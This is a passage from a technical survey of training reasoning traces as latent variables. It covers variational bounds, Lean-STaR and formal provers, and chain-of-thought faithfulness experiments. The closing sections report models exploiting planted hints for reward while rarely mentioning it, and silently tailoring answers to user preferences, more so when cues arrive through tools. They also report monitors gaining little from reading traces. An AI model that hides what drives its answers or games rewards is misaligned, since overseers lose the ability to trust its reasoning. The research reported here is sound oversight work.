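= E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x))

where E_q is the average over traces drawn from the proposer. Statisticians call this the evidence lower bound, "evidence" being another name for the marginal likelihood. Training that raises such a bound in place of the likelihood itself is called variational.

The first term measures how probable the right answer is given the proposer's traces. A proposer could maximise this term by writing the answer into the trace. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises that. It is the average of log[q(z|x,y)/p(z|x)] over the proposer's traces. It is zero if the proposer and the reasoning model write every trace with the same probability, and it grows when the proposer writes traces that the reasoning model would rarely write without seeing the answer.

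The gap between the two sides of the inequality is KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x,y)), the divergence between the proposer and the posterior over traces. It is zero when the proposer matches the posterior.

In the earlier example, the model wrote a sound trace with probability 0.5, a lucky one with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, so log p(y|x) = log 0.7 = −0.36. If the proposer writes only sound traces, the first term is 0 and the divergence is log(1/0.5) = 0.69, so the bound is −0.69. If it also writes lucky traces, in the posterior's proportions of 71 percent sound and 29 percent lucky, the first term is still 0 but the divergence falls to 0.36, which raises the bound to −0.36, equal to log p(y|x).

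Zhou and colleagues tighten the bound by drawing K traces per question and averaging the ratios before taking the logarithm. In training, each trace then gets a weight proportional to

ρ = [p(z|x) / q(z|x,y)] p(y|x,z)

The ratio corrects for how often the proposer writes each kind of trace. If 90 percent of its traces are sound and 10 percent are lucky, a sound trace gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a lucky one gets 0.2/0.1 = 2. Multiplying each weight by how often that kind of trace appears restores the posterior's proportions of 5 sound to 2 lucky.

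### How the two models train each other

The proposer's prompt contains the question followed by an "answer hint", and one version includes the instruction to "reverse-engineer the logical steps". The hint can contain much more than an answer. In one example, the question is which figure is the same as an equiangular parallelogram, and the hint is a full worked solution that concludes it is a rectangle. The proposer's trace begins "Okay, let me try to figure out this problem", goes through the options one by one, and repeatedly rechecks the conclusion already given in the hint.

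Zhou and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. The reasoning model writes several traces for each question without the hint, then several answers after each trace. The share of right answers estimates p(y|x,z).
2. The proposer trains to write these same traces with the hint in view. Traces with a higher share of right answers count for more.
3. The proposer writes K new traces for each question.
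4. The reasoning model trains on the new traces, weighted by ρ, without the hint. The loop then starts again.

In step 2, Zhou and colleagues train the proposer by minimising KL(p(z|x,y) ‖ q(z|x,y)), using samples from the reasoning model. The proposer therefore learns to imitate traces written without access to the answer, few of which reveal it early. Raising the bound directly would minimise the divergence in the opposite direction and require training the proposer on its own samples, which they report tends to make it leak the answer into the trace.

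Zhou and colleagues ran this loop only once, and they started from existing reasoning traces rather than from questions and answers alone. Their dataset, Bespoke-Stratos-17k, pairs 16,710 mathematics and coding problems with long traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. They first trained both the reasoning model and the proposer on this dataset. The proposer then wrote eight traces per question, and they trained the final model on the highest-weighted of these and the original trace.

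The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of competition mathematics.

| Starting model | Before training | Original traces only | Original and proposed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.4 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.3 | 58.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the original traces, and the proposer added between 2 and 4 points. It helped more with code, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the medium problems of LiveCodeBench from 19.5 to 33.7 percent. It made almost no difference on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

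The hint seems to matter. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the proposer's traces with ones the reasoning model had written without a hint, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.2 percent in mathematics, worse than with the original traces alone.

Two other comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. With just 1,000 questions, the method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.4 to 45.4 percent, but the proposer had already learned from about 16 times as many traces. The method also beat General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained with GRPO, by 14 points. That model hadn't trained on the Bespoke-Stratos traces, so the result doesn't show much about which objective is better.

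### The link to reinforcement learning

Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then simply p(y|x), and its gradient is

∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)

For any one question, reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model in the same direction as latent-variable training. The two updates differ in size by the factor p(y|x), which also separates STaR's objective from TRICE's. This factor is 0.9 for a question the model solves 90 percent of the time and 0.1 for one it solves 10 percent of the time.

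Zhou and colleagues find the same factor in rejection sampling. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1−p)), which turns the factor into √(p/(1−p)). The factor is then 3 for the easier question and 1/3 for the harder one, so the ratio is still nine to one. They describe this as a systematic bias toward easier questions.

The bias is relative to the log-likelihood, so the easy question doesn't necessarily get the bigger update. The factor multiplies ∇log p, which is usually larger for hard questions because they have more room to improve. In a simple case where one parameter sets the log-odds of a right answer, ∇log p equals 1 − p, and the updates are as follows.

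| Objective | Size of update | Solved 90% of the time | Solved 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Expected reward | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Here reinforcement learning gives the two questions equal weight, whereas the log-likelihood gives the harder one nine times the weight of the easier one. Reinforcement learning gives very hard questions little weight: at a success rate of 1 percent, the update for expected reward is only 0.01. How much this matters in practice is unclear, because none of the paper's ablations changes the factor alone.

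Changing the factor also can't help if the model never finds a right answer. With eight attempts per question, a model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts will fail all eight 43 percent of the time, and one that succeeds on 1 percent will fail all eight 92 percent of the time. A proposer that sees the answer can still supply a trace to learn from.

### Sampling the posterior without seeing the answer

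A learned sampler doesn't need the answer as input. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, used generative flow networks, which train a model to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. They set the reward of a trace z to p(z|x) p(y|x,z), as computed by the original language model. For a given question x and answer y, this is the posterior times a constant, so a perfectly trained sampler draws from the posterior. For reasoning tasks, the sampler's only input is the question, so it can also be used on new questions.

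Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to produce high-reward outputs, which doesn't require it to reproduce a whole distribution. Hu and colleagues show this by asking a model for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model produced some numbers much more often than others. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model gave valid numbers, but their distribution was still badly skewed because every valid number earned the same reward. Flow-network training made the distribution almost perfectly uniform.

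They then trained GPT-J to add and subtract with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The training data was 1,000 questions with answers and 50 worked examples, all with three or four numbers. The results, in percent of new problems solved, were:

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
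| Flow network | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO found sequences that earned high rewards but weren't valid calls to the calculator. The original model scored reasoning inaccurately, and PPO exploited its errors. Matching the whole distribution was more robust to these errors.

The advantage was less consistent on a second task, deciding whether a sentence from a film review was subjective. With 10 labelled examples, the flow network scored 71.4 percent and supervised fine-tuning 64.3. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7 percent against 87.7.

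### Training without an answer checker

Zhou and colleagues' best mathematics results relied on a program to check answers, which many subjects lack. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoVRL, which instead rewards each trace with log p(y|x,z), the log-probability the model assigns to the reference answer after that trace. This reward is the first term of the lower bound. CoVRL therefore needs reference answers, but it doesn't need anything to grade the model's attempts.

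CoVRL also uses a single model, with one prompt that asks for reasoning and then an answer, and another that gives the answer and asks for the reasoning behind it. Each training question gets one of the prompts at random, and training treats the traces as samples from a distribution that averages the token probabilities under the two prompts. Always showing the answer during training would be risky because the model won't have it in use. The divergence term discourages answer-guided traces that would be improbable without the answer, but it doesn't ensure that training covers all the traces the model would write on its own.

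Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions and raised its average score on nine benchmarks from 37.8 to 50.2 percent. The best of five other methods without a checker reached 47.9. Gains were smaller for models already trained to reason, such as Qwen3-14B, which went from 61.6 to 62.5. Three language models acting as judges also rated the new traces 0.10 to 0.19 points higher for logical validity on a five-point scale.

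The divergence term was essential. When Wen and colleagues cut its weight to a tenth, the average score fell to 27.4 percent, well below the model's starting score. The answer-guided traces had become too different from what the model would write on its own.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) also rewards traces for how well they predict the reference answer, and considers several ways of combining the answer's token probabilities, including ordinary and geometric averages. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) applies the many-trace bound to robots, with written reasoning as the latent variable between a robot's observations and its actions. *ReGuLaR* (2026) uses a lower bound of the same type to train reasoning in hidden vectors.

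### Does this teach models to rationalize?

A person who already knows the answer can usually find an argument for it. If a proposer does the same, a model trained on its traces may learn to justify answers instead of working them out.

In principle, the exact posterior, p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x), limits this problem because conditioning on the answer can raise a trace's probability by a factor of at most 1/p(y|x). If the model solves a question 10 percent of the time, that factor is at most ten, so a rationalization it would write once in a billion attempts has a posterior probability of at most one in a hundred million. Sampling from the exact posterior gives the same distribution of traces as letting the model work unaided and discarding its failures.

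This addresses only the concern that the second model sees the answer. If the original model already tends to guess first and invent a justification afterwards, the posterior also includes traces with invented justifications.

A language model with the answer in its prompt is also not an exact sampler. It writes the text it has learned to write after an answer, which can be very different from what it would write before reaching one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the resulting harm. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems, once given only the problem and once also given the answer and asked to reason towards it. They kept only traces with right answers and trained a copy of the model on each set.

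The copy trained on unaided traces scored 95.1 percent on MATH-500, about the same as the original model, while the copy trained on answer-guided traces scored 78.9 percent. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the two copies scored 71.7 and 44.4 percent, respectively. The unaided traces had been filtered for correct answers, so they were effectively samples from the exact posterior. The experiment therefore compares training on the exact posterior with training on a crude approximation to it, and only the approximation lowered accuracy.

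Forty-seven percent of the answer-guided traces stated the answer in their first fifth, compared with 27 percent of the unaided ones. The copy trained on them also learned to state an answer early and, when it wasn't given the answer, often wrote at length without finishing. Most of the harm came from the instruction. When Lee and colleagues still showed the model the answer but asked it to derive the answer before stating it, the score recovered to 90.7 percent, and two more neutral instructions brought it to about 94 percent. Scores on multiple-choice tests did not fall.

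Zhou and colleagues got the opposite result: their answer hints improved the final model. Their proposer had been trained to imitate unaided reasoning, while Lee and colleagues used one without this training and didn't weight its traces. Zhou and colleagues also started from weaker models with more to gain, and the original traces made up half of their final training data. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

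The weights in Variational Reasoning are also a weaker safeguard in practice than in theory. The exact ratio p(z|x)/q(z|x,y) would give almost no weight to a trace that the model wouldn't have written unaided, but it varies wildly over thousands of tokens, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with its geometric mean per token. Suppose a 1,000-token trace leaks the answer in a single token that the reasoning model would write one time in a million, and is otherwise equally probable under both models. The true ratio is about 0.000001, while the geometric mean is 0.986. The leak therefore reduces the trace's weight by only about 1.4 percent, and it may raise the weight by more than that because it makes the right answer easier to predict.

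Telling the proposer not to reveal the answer until the end doesn't solve the problem either. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the answer reduced a model's uncertainty about each next token. The instruction removed some of the answer's words from the trace, but it made the model's predictions depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. They got better results by having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill it in. Training on those traces improved scores by up to 10 points over training on traces written under the instruction.

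## Lean-STaR: unwritten thoughts and checked steps in formal proofs

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write theorems and proofs in it precisely enough for a computer to check every step, without a language model as grader. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians and uses it mainly because of Mathlib, Lean's large library of checked mathematics.

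### States, tactics and missing thoughts

A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called tactics. Before each tactic there is a state, which lists the known facts and the goals still to prove.

Suppose the theorem is that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic "induction k" splits this into two goals. For k = 0, the goal is n + 0 ≤ m + 0, which follows from the assumption that n ≤ m. For the other goal, n + k ≤ m + k is given, and n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1) must be proved. One tactic cancels the 1 on both sides, and another uses the given fact to prove what is left. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error.

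Mathlib contains the tactics of such a proof but not the reason its writer chose induction. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, treat that reason as a latent variable. Write s for the state, a for the next tactic, and t for a thought in ordinary language that comes between them. Then

p(a|s) = Σ_t p(t|s) p(a|t,s)

This is the marginal likelihood again, applied to one step of a proof, with the state as the question and the tactic as the answer.

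Lin and colleagues trained a model to write these thoughts in three stages:

1. Train it on 231,240 pairs of states and human-written tactics from Mathlib.
2. Show GPT-4 about 52,000 of these pairs and ask for a thought leading from each state to its tactic. Train the model to write the thought and then the tactic.
3. Have the model try to prove the library's theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Keep the thoughts and tactics from proofs that Lean accepts, add them to the training data, and train again.

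The third stage is called expert iteration. Each attempt could use at most five tactics, so the model learned only from its short proofs.

The second stage resembles the rationalization step in STaR, since GPT-4 is given the tactic it has to explain. Without the tactic, it was poor at producing the right thought. The prompt specifies a thought of about two sentences that starts from the goal, doesn't name the tactic and doesn't sound like hindsight. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such instructions can hide the answer's influence without removing it.

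In one of the examples, the state is

¬(n ≠ 0 ∧ a ≠ 0) ↔ n = 0 ∨ a = 0

which says that "n and a are not both nonzero" means the same as "n is zero or a is zero". (Here a is a number.) The tactic is "simp only [not_and_or, ne_eq, not_not]", which tells Lean to simplify with three rules. The rule not_and_or turns the left side into ¬(n ≠ 0) ∨ ¬(a ≠ 0). The rule ne_eq rewrites n ≠ 0 as ¬(n = 0), and not_not cancels the double negations. Both sides are now the same.

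The strategy in GPT-4's thought is roughly to turn the negated "and" into an "or" of negations and then simplify. But the thought gives the general rule as "¬(P ∧ Q) is equivalent to P = 0 ∨ Q = 0", which confuses the statements P and Q with the numbers n and a. The correct equivalent is ¬P ∨ ¬Q. The thought went into the training data anyway, because Lean checks only the tactic.

### The results, then and now

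Lin and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models on miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 test problems from school and competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems proved in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Training | InternLM2 | InternLM2-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 28.7 | 40.9 |
| Human tactics | 29.5 | 41.3 |
| Human tactics, then expert iteration without thoughts | 30.7 | 43.0 |
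| GPT-4's thoughts | 32.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4's thoughts, then one round of expert iteration | 34.0 | 45.4 |

The paper's conclusion reports an increase from 30.3 to 36.1 percent for InternLM2. The first figure comes from a tree search with the original model, and the second from 64 separate attempts after two rounds of expert iteration. However, the model trained on human tactics alone also scored 30.3 percent with 64 attempts, so a fairer comparison happens to give the same gap.

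The stronger model solved 45.4 percent of the problems with thoughts and 43.0 percent with expert iteration without them, a difference of six problems. The thoughts helped much more when the model had many attempts. With a single attempt, InternLM2 solved 21.7 percent with thoughts and 20.9 percent without. Lin and colleagues suggest that the thoughts make the model's attempts more varied. If so, a thought can help by leading the model to try a different approach, even if its reasoning is unsound. They didn't edit the thoughts to see whether the tactics changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the thoughts' content.

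These scores are now only of historical interest. On PutnamBench, a harder set of problems from a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, the best provers of early 2025 solved seven. By the end of September 2026, five systems on the leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026) had solved all 672. One of them, described on Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page, took about six hours and $74 per problem.

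Some strong provers now use general-purpose models instead of specialised ones. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, announced a system built on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 that solved the whole 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, also use such models to write Lean proofs.

At least some newer provers still use informal thoughts. The prover in *Aristotle* (2025) writes a hidden chain of thought before each step, along with comments and tactics. The hidden text isn't available at later steps, so the comments carry earlier thinking forward. The developers forced the model to write comments early in training, but later the reinforcement-learning reward was enough to keep them everywhere. The developers take this as confirmation that the comments help the search. That is plausible, but the model might also have kept the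 habit from early training because nothing discouraged it.

### What Lean checks and what it ignores

A prover like Lean-STaR produces two intermediate variables, the formal proof and the informal thoughts. Let x be a theorem, z a formal proof, and t all the thoughts written along the way. Let c(z,x) be 1 if Lean accepts z as a proof of x and 0 otherwise. The probability that an attempt succeeds is

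p(success|x) = Σ_z Σ_t p(z,t|x) c(z,x)

In TRICE, the corresponding term depended only on the final answer, so a trace with two cancelling errors could pass. Here c depends on every step of z, so a formal proof with an invalid step fails. But c doesn't depend on t, so if a bad thought comes before a good tactic, expert iteration keeps both and trains the model to write both.

This happens in one of Lean-STaR's own proofs, where a thought contains a calculation error but the proof is valid because the next tactic, nlinarith, leaves the arithmetic to Lean. Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage of combining a language model with a proof assistant. It is an advantage for proving theorems, but a drawback for someone reading the thoughts to learn why the theorem is true.

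The thoughts can also describe a different argument from the one in the proof. In a competition problem whose solution is x = 13, the model's last thought is to rearrange an equation to isolate x. The next tactic is again nlinarith, which derives a contradiction from inequalities. In another problem, the model must find a number p that satisfies an inequality. Its thought is that p = 0 will work, and its tactic supplies 0. Lean accepts both proofs, so its acceptance doesn't show whether a thought accurately describes the proof.

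### Treating the whole proof as missing

Expert iteration can start from a list of theorem statements without human-written proofs of those theorems, treating each entire proof as unannotated.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, showed that this works for language models. Their model first learned from human proofs in Mathlib. It then searched for proofs of a set of statements, trained on the proofs it found, and searched again. If the statements vary enough in difficulty, training on proofs of the easier ones helps the model prove harder ones. Over eight rounds on about 25,000 Mathlib theorems, the share of other Mathlib theorems the model could prove with one search each rose from 56.3 to 62.6 percent. For the same amount of computation, alternating search with training worked much better than search alone.

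Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, did this on a much larger scale. They used language models to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean and added an existing collection, for a total of 1.78 million formal statements. A prover made 16 attempts at a complete proof of each statement, and Lean checked them. If several were valid, they kept one at random. They trained a new prover on the valid proofs they kept and repeated the process for eight rounds. The final model solved 57.6 percent of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem.

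Picking a valid proof at random samples from the posterior over proofs. If a prover proves a theorem on one attempt in ten, it has about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one valid proof in 16 attempts. When it does, the theorem contributes one proof to the training data, the same as a theorem the prover gets right every time. Hard theorems therefore get nearly as much weight as easy ones once the prover can solve them occasionally, much as they do in TRICE.

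The methods so far learn only that a proof failed. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) also uses Lean's error messages. These fall into a few common types, three of which accounted for more than half of one prover's failures on miniF2F. Li and colleagues collected pairs of failed and successful proofs of the same theorem and had Claude write an analysis leading from the failed proof and its error message to the successful one. As in Lean-STaR, this is a thought written after the fact. After training on these examples, the prover repaired its own failed proofs, and the successful repairs became new training data.

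With 256 attempts per problem, this raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved by Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter successor to Goedel-Prover, from 41 to 110 out of 660. Training the same model on its own successful proofs, without repairs, raised it only to 44, so more training data alone doesn't explain the improvement. On miniF2F, with 64 attempts, the score rose from 84.4 to 86.9 percent.

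### One theorem, many valid proofs

Lean's check rules out invalid proofs, but different valid proofs of the same theorem can pass it. For example, an Anthropic model formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 that follows a 1995 account of the original argument. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the blogger had been formalizing a more modern proof.

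Valid proofs of the same theorem can also differ greatly in length. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs. A simple program first removes tactics that have no effect. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round.

Their system cut a prover's shortest proof of one Putnam problem from 1,097 tokens to 76. The average length fell from 334 tokens to 75 across 194 miniF2F proofs, and from 1,468 to 811 across 75 PutnamBench proofs. They also shortened a 4,357-line proof of a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem by 44 percent. The original formal proof had 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

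Suppose a prover writes a short valid proof of a theorem with probability 0.01 and a bloated valid proof with probability 0.19. A proof that Lean accepts is then bloated with probability 0.19/0.20, or 95 percent. Expert iteration keeps valid proofs in the same proportions as the prover writes them, so it will mostly train the prover on bloated proofs.

Reinforcement learning can make proofs more bloated. When Lin, Tang and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover further with GRPO, its miniF2F score rose from 57.5 to 60.5 percent, but its average proof length rose from 298 to 355. Average uses of "try", which runs a tactic and carries on whether or not it works, rose from 1.5 to 5.2 per proof. Another method, direct preference optimization, raised that average to 10.9. Adding a length penalty reduced it to 1.1 and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

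Preferring short proofs doesn't mean choosing the most informative ones either. Gu and colleagues found that Lean took much longer to check some shortened proofs, usually because a brute-force search through cases had replaced a more efficient argument.

Deleting a step from a formal proof and rechecking the proof shows whether the proof needs that step, but not whether the model needed it to write the rest. Even if a tactic has no effect in Lean, the model could still attend to it when writing the next tactic, and might have written something else without it.

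### A valid proof and a faithful account

Some researchers ask for more than validity from a formal proof. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) calls a formal proof faithful if it reflects how an informal argument reaches its conclusion. It introduces a method for Euclidean geometry that splits the informal argument into segments and formalizes them while keeping that structure.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SubgoalXL*, build a similar requirement into training. They work in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and use an informal plan made up of subgoals. Their method treats the formal statement and proof as random variables and rewards a proof according to

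log p(plan | statement, proof)

which is high if a separate model can predict the plan from the proof. They remove the comments from the proof first, so the plan can't simply be copied from them. With 64 attempts per problem, the system solved 39.3 percent of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 36.5 percent without subgoals. The full system reached 56.1 percent, but it used 16,384 attempts.

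This reward favours proofs that match their plans, but a plan and a proof can match without either being faithful to the computation that produced them. A model could recall a proof from its training data and write a plan to go with it. It could also try hundreds of unsuccessful approaches before finding one that works, as the repair system does, and the finished proof would contain none of the failed attempts.

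Lean's check establishes that the theorem follows as stated in the code, but that may not be the theorem somebody had in mind. Lin, Tang and colleagues at first counted eight solved PutnamBench problems, then dropped one because its formal statement was wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the same post says that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did.

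Lean can also have bugs, and Xena mentions one that affected its soundness. To limit this risk, Lean relies on a small trusted core, and other programs can independently check an exported proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

If the code states the right theorem and the check is sound, the proof establishes the theorem no matter who or what wrote it. But the check doesn't show how the model found the proof, so to see whether Lean-STaR had memorised its proofs, Lin, Sun and colleagues compared them with the ones published alongside miniF2F. Of the 64 solved problems with a published proof, seven had a Lean-STaR proof identical to the published one, and six of those proofs were a single simple tactic. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely in most cases, but the model could still have learned an argument from its training data and written it differently.

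## Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but no such program exists for a trace in ordinary language, and the text alone doesn't show whether it gives the real reasons for the answer. Researchers therefore supply one of the reasons themselves by planting a hint in the question. If the answer changes, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

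The usual test goes like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model's answer changes to the hinted option on 200 questions, and 100 of those traces mention the hint, for a mention rate of 50 percent. Some of the answers may have changed by chance, because a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. If 20 would have changed without the hint, and none of those 20 traces mentions it, then the hint changed only 180 answers, and the mention rate among those is about 56 percent.

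The hint usually points to a wrong option because, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) explains, a model that picks a correct hinted option may have known the answer without the hint.

The mention rate, which many papers call "faithfulness", is a narrower measure than that name suggests. A trace can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else about how the model reached its answer.

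The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise one of its experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The prompt's options were ordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to choose that letter, and their traces never mentioned the pattern. When the letter was wrong, the models still argued for it in detail in their traces. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

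### Anthropic's study of reasoning models

Those two models wrote traces only when a prompt told them to. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the test on two models with training in long reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their paper is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), who repeated the test in *Lie to Me*, describes its six types of hint:

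- **Sycophancy:** an expert's opinion that the answer is B.
- **Consistency:** a claim that the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation.
- **Visual pattern:** a cue in the layout. In Young's version, the hinted option always comes first.
- **Metadata:** tags around the question that seem to contain the answer key.
- **Grader hacking:** information about which answer the automatic grader will accept. Anthropic gave this as a piece of Python code.
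- **Unethical information:** a statement that the answer comes from unauthorised access to the key.

The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, 25 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 percent of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned the hint.

The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity can't be the main reason for the omissions.

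Chen and colleagues also tested whether further reinforcement learning would make traces mention hints more often. Training on final answers raised the mention rate modestly at first, and then the gains levelled off. In other experiments, training led models to exploit hints for reward, a form of reward hacking, and the traces mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time. One would expect this from the mathematics of TRICE, because a reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the trace mentions the hint. Any improvement therefore has to come as a side effect.

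Reasoning models may still mention hints more often than the models they were built from. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company, mentioned them 7 percent of the time.

### The same test on newer models

Young tested the six hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from the same two sources. The hints changed 10,276 answers, excluding the visual pattern hint, which rarely had an effect. A Claude model judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

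DeepSeek-R1 had a mention rate of 74.8 percent, nearly double Anthropic's figure for nominally the same model. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Mention rates from different studies therefore can't be compared as if only the models differed.

The choice of judge alone makes a large difference to the measured rate of acknowledgment. Young also scored the same traces by searching for key phrases and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives the percentage of traces that acknowledged each hint.

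| Hint | Claude as judge | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader hacking | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unethical information | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. Nearly all of these traces contain words like "the professor believes", but the Claude judge decided that the answer depended on the hint in only about half of them. The judge might reject a trace that mentions the professor but then claims to reach the same answer independently.

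Young found no consistent link between the length of a model's traces and its mention rate. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Young compared different models, while Anthropic compared traces that mentioned the hint with traces that didn't.

In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 percent of traces contained words related to the hint, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. It may instead arise because final answers are often short and leave out most of the trace, but the person reading the answer still doesn't learn about the hint.

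#### Hints that arrive through a tool

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses information about the user's own views as the hint, which is closer to what models see in daily use than a line about a Stanford professor. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the prompt includes evidence of the user's politics. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browser history. It appears either in the user's message or as the output of a tool, as if the model had looked up the user's files.

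Their measure is stricter than a mention. The trace has to record a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. They also count silent following, meaning answers that match the preference with no such record:

silent following = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose traces record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60 percent of the traces for those answers record the decision to follow it, then 20 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue with no record of that decision.

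Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, including large ones from 2026 such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In all 15, the decision appeared in the traces less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same text came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The models silently followed the cue 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came through a tool. The absolute rates depend on the judge here too, but the main pattern also appeared with a second judge from another company.

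Instructions in the system prompt didn't reliably help. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in silent following between cues from tools and cues in the user's message in seven models, and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without mentioning them.

They also gave the transcripts to a monitor, another language model that rated how much each answer had been tailored to the user. They scored the monitor's performance on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Given the question, answer and trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Including the trace raised its score by at most 0.02 for cues in the user's message and had no detectable benefit for cues from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the trace.

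#### Hints that take work to decode

All of these cues are easy to use. A model can use "the answer is B" in a single forward pass, without writing anything about it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) looks at hints that a model has to work out first, such as an arithmetic expression whose result points to an option. The eleven models in its experiments usually wrote the calculation down, which exposed the hint.

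The theorems about serial computation would predict this for hints too hard to decode in one run. More surprisingly, the models also tended to write out the decoding when they could have done it silently. The paper conjectures that their training has entrenched the habit. The experiment gave the models no reason to conceal the hint, so it doesn't show what they would do if they had a reason to.

### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

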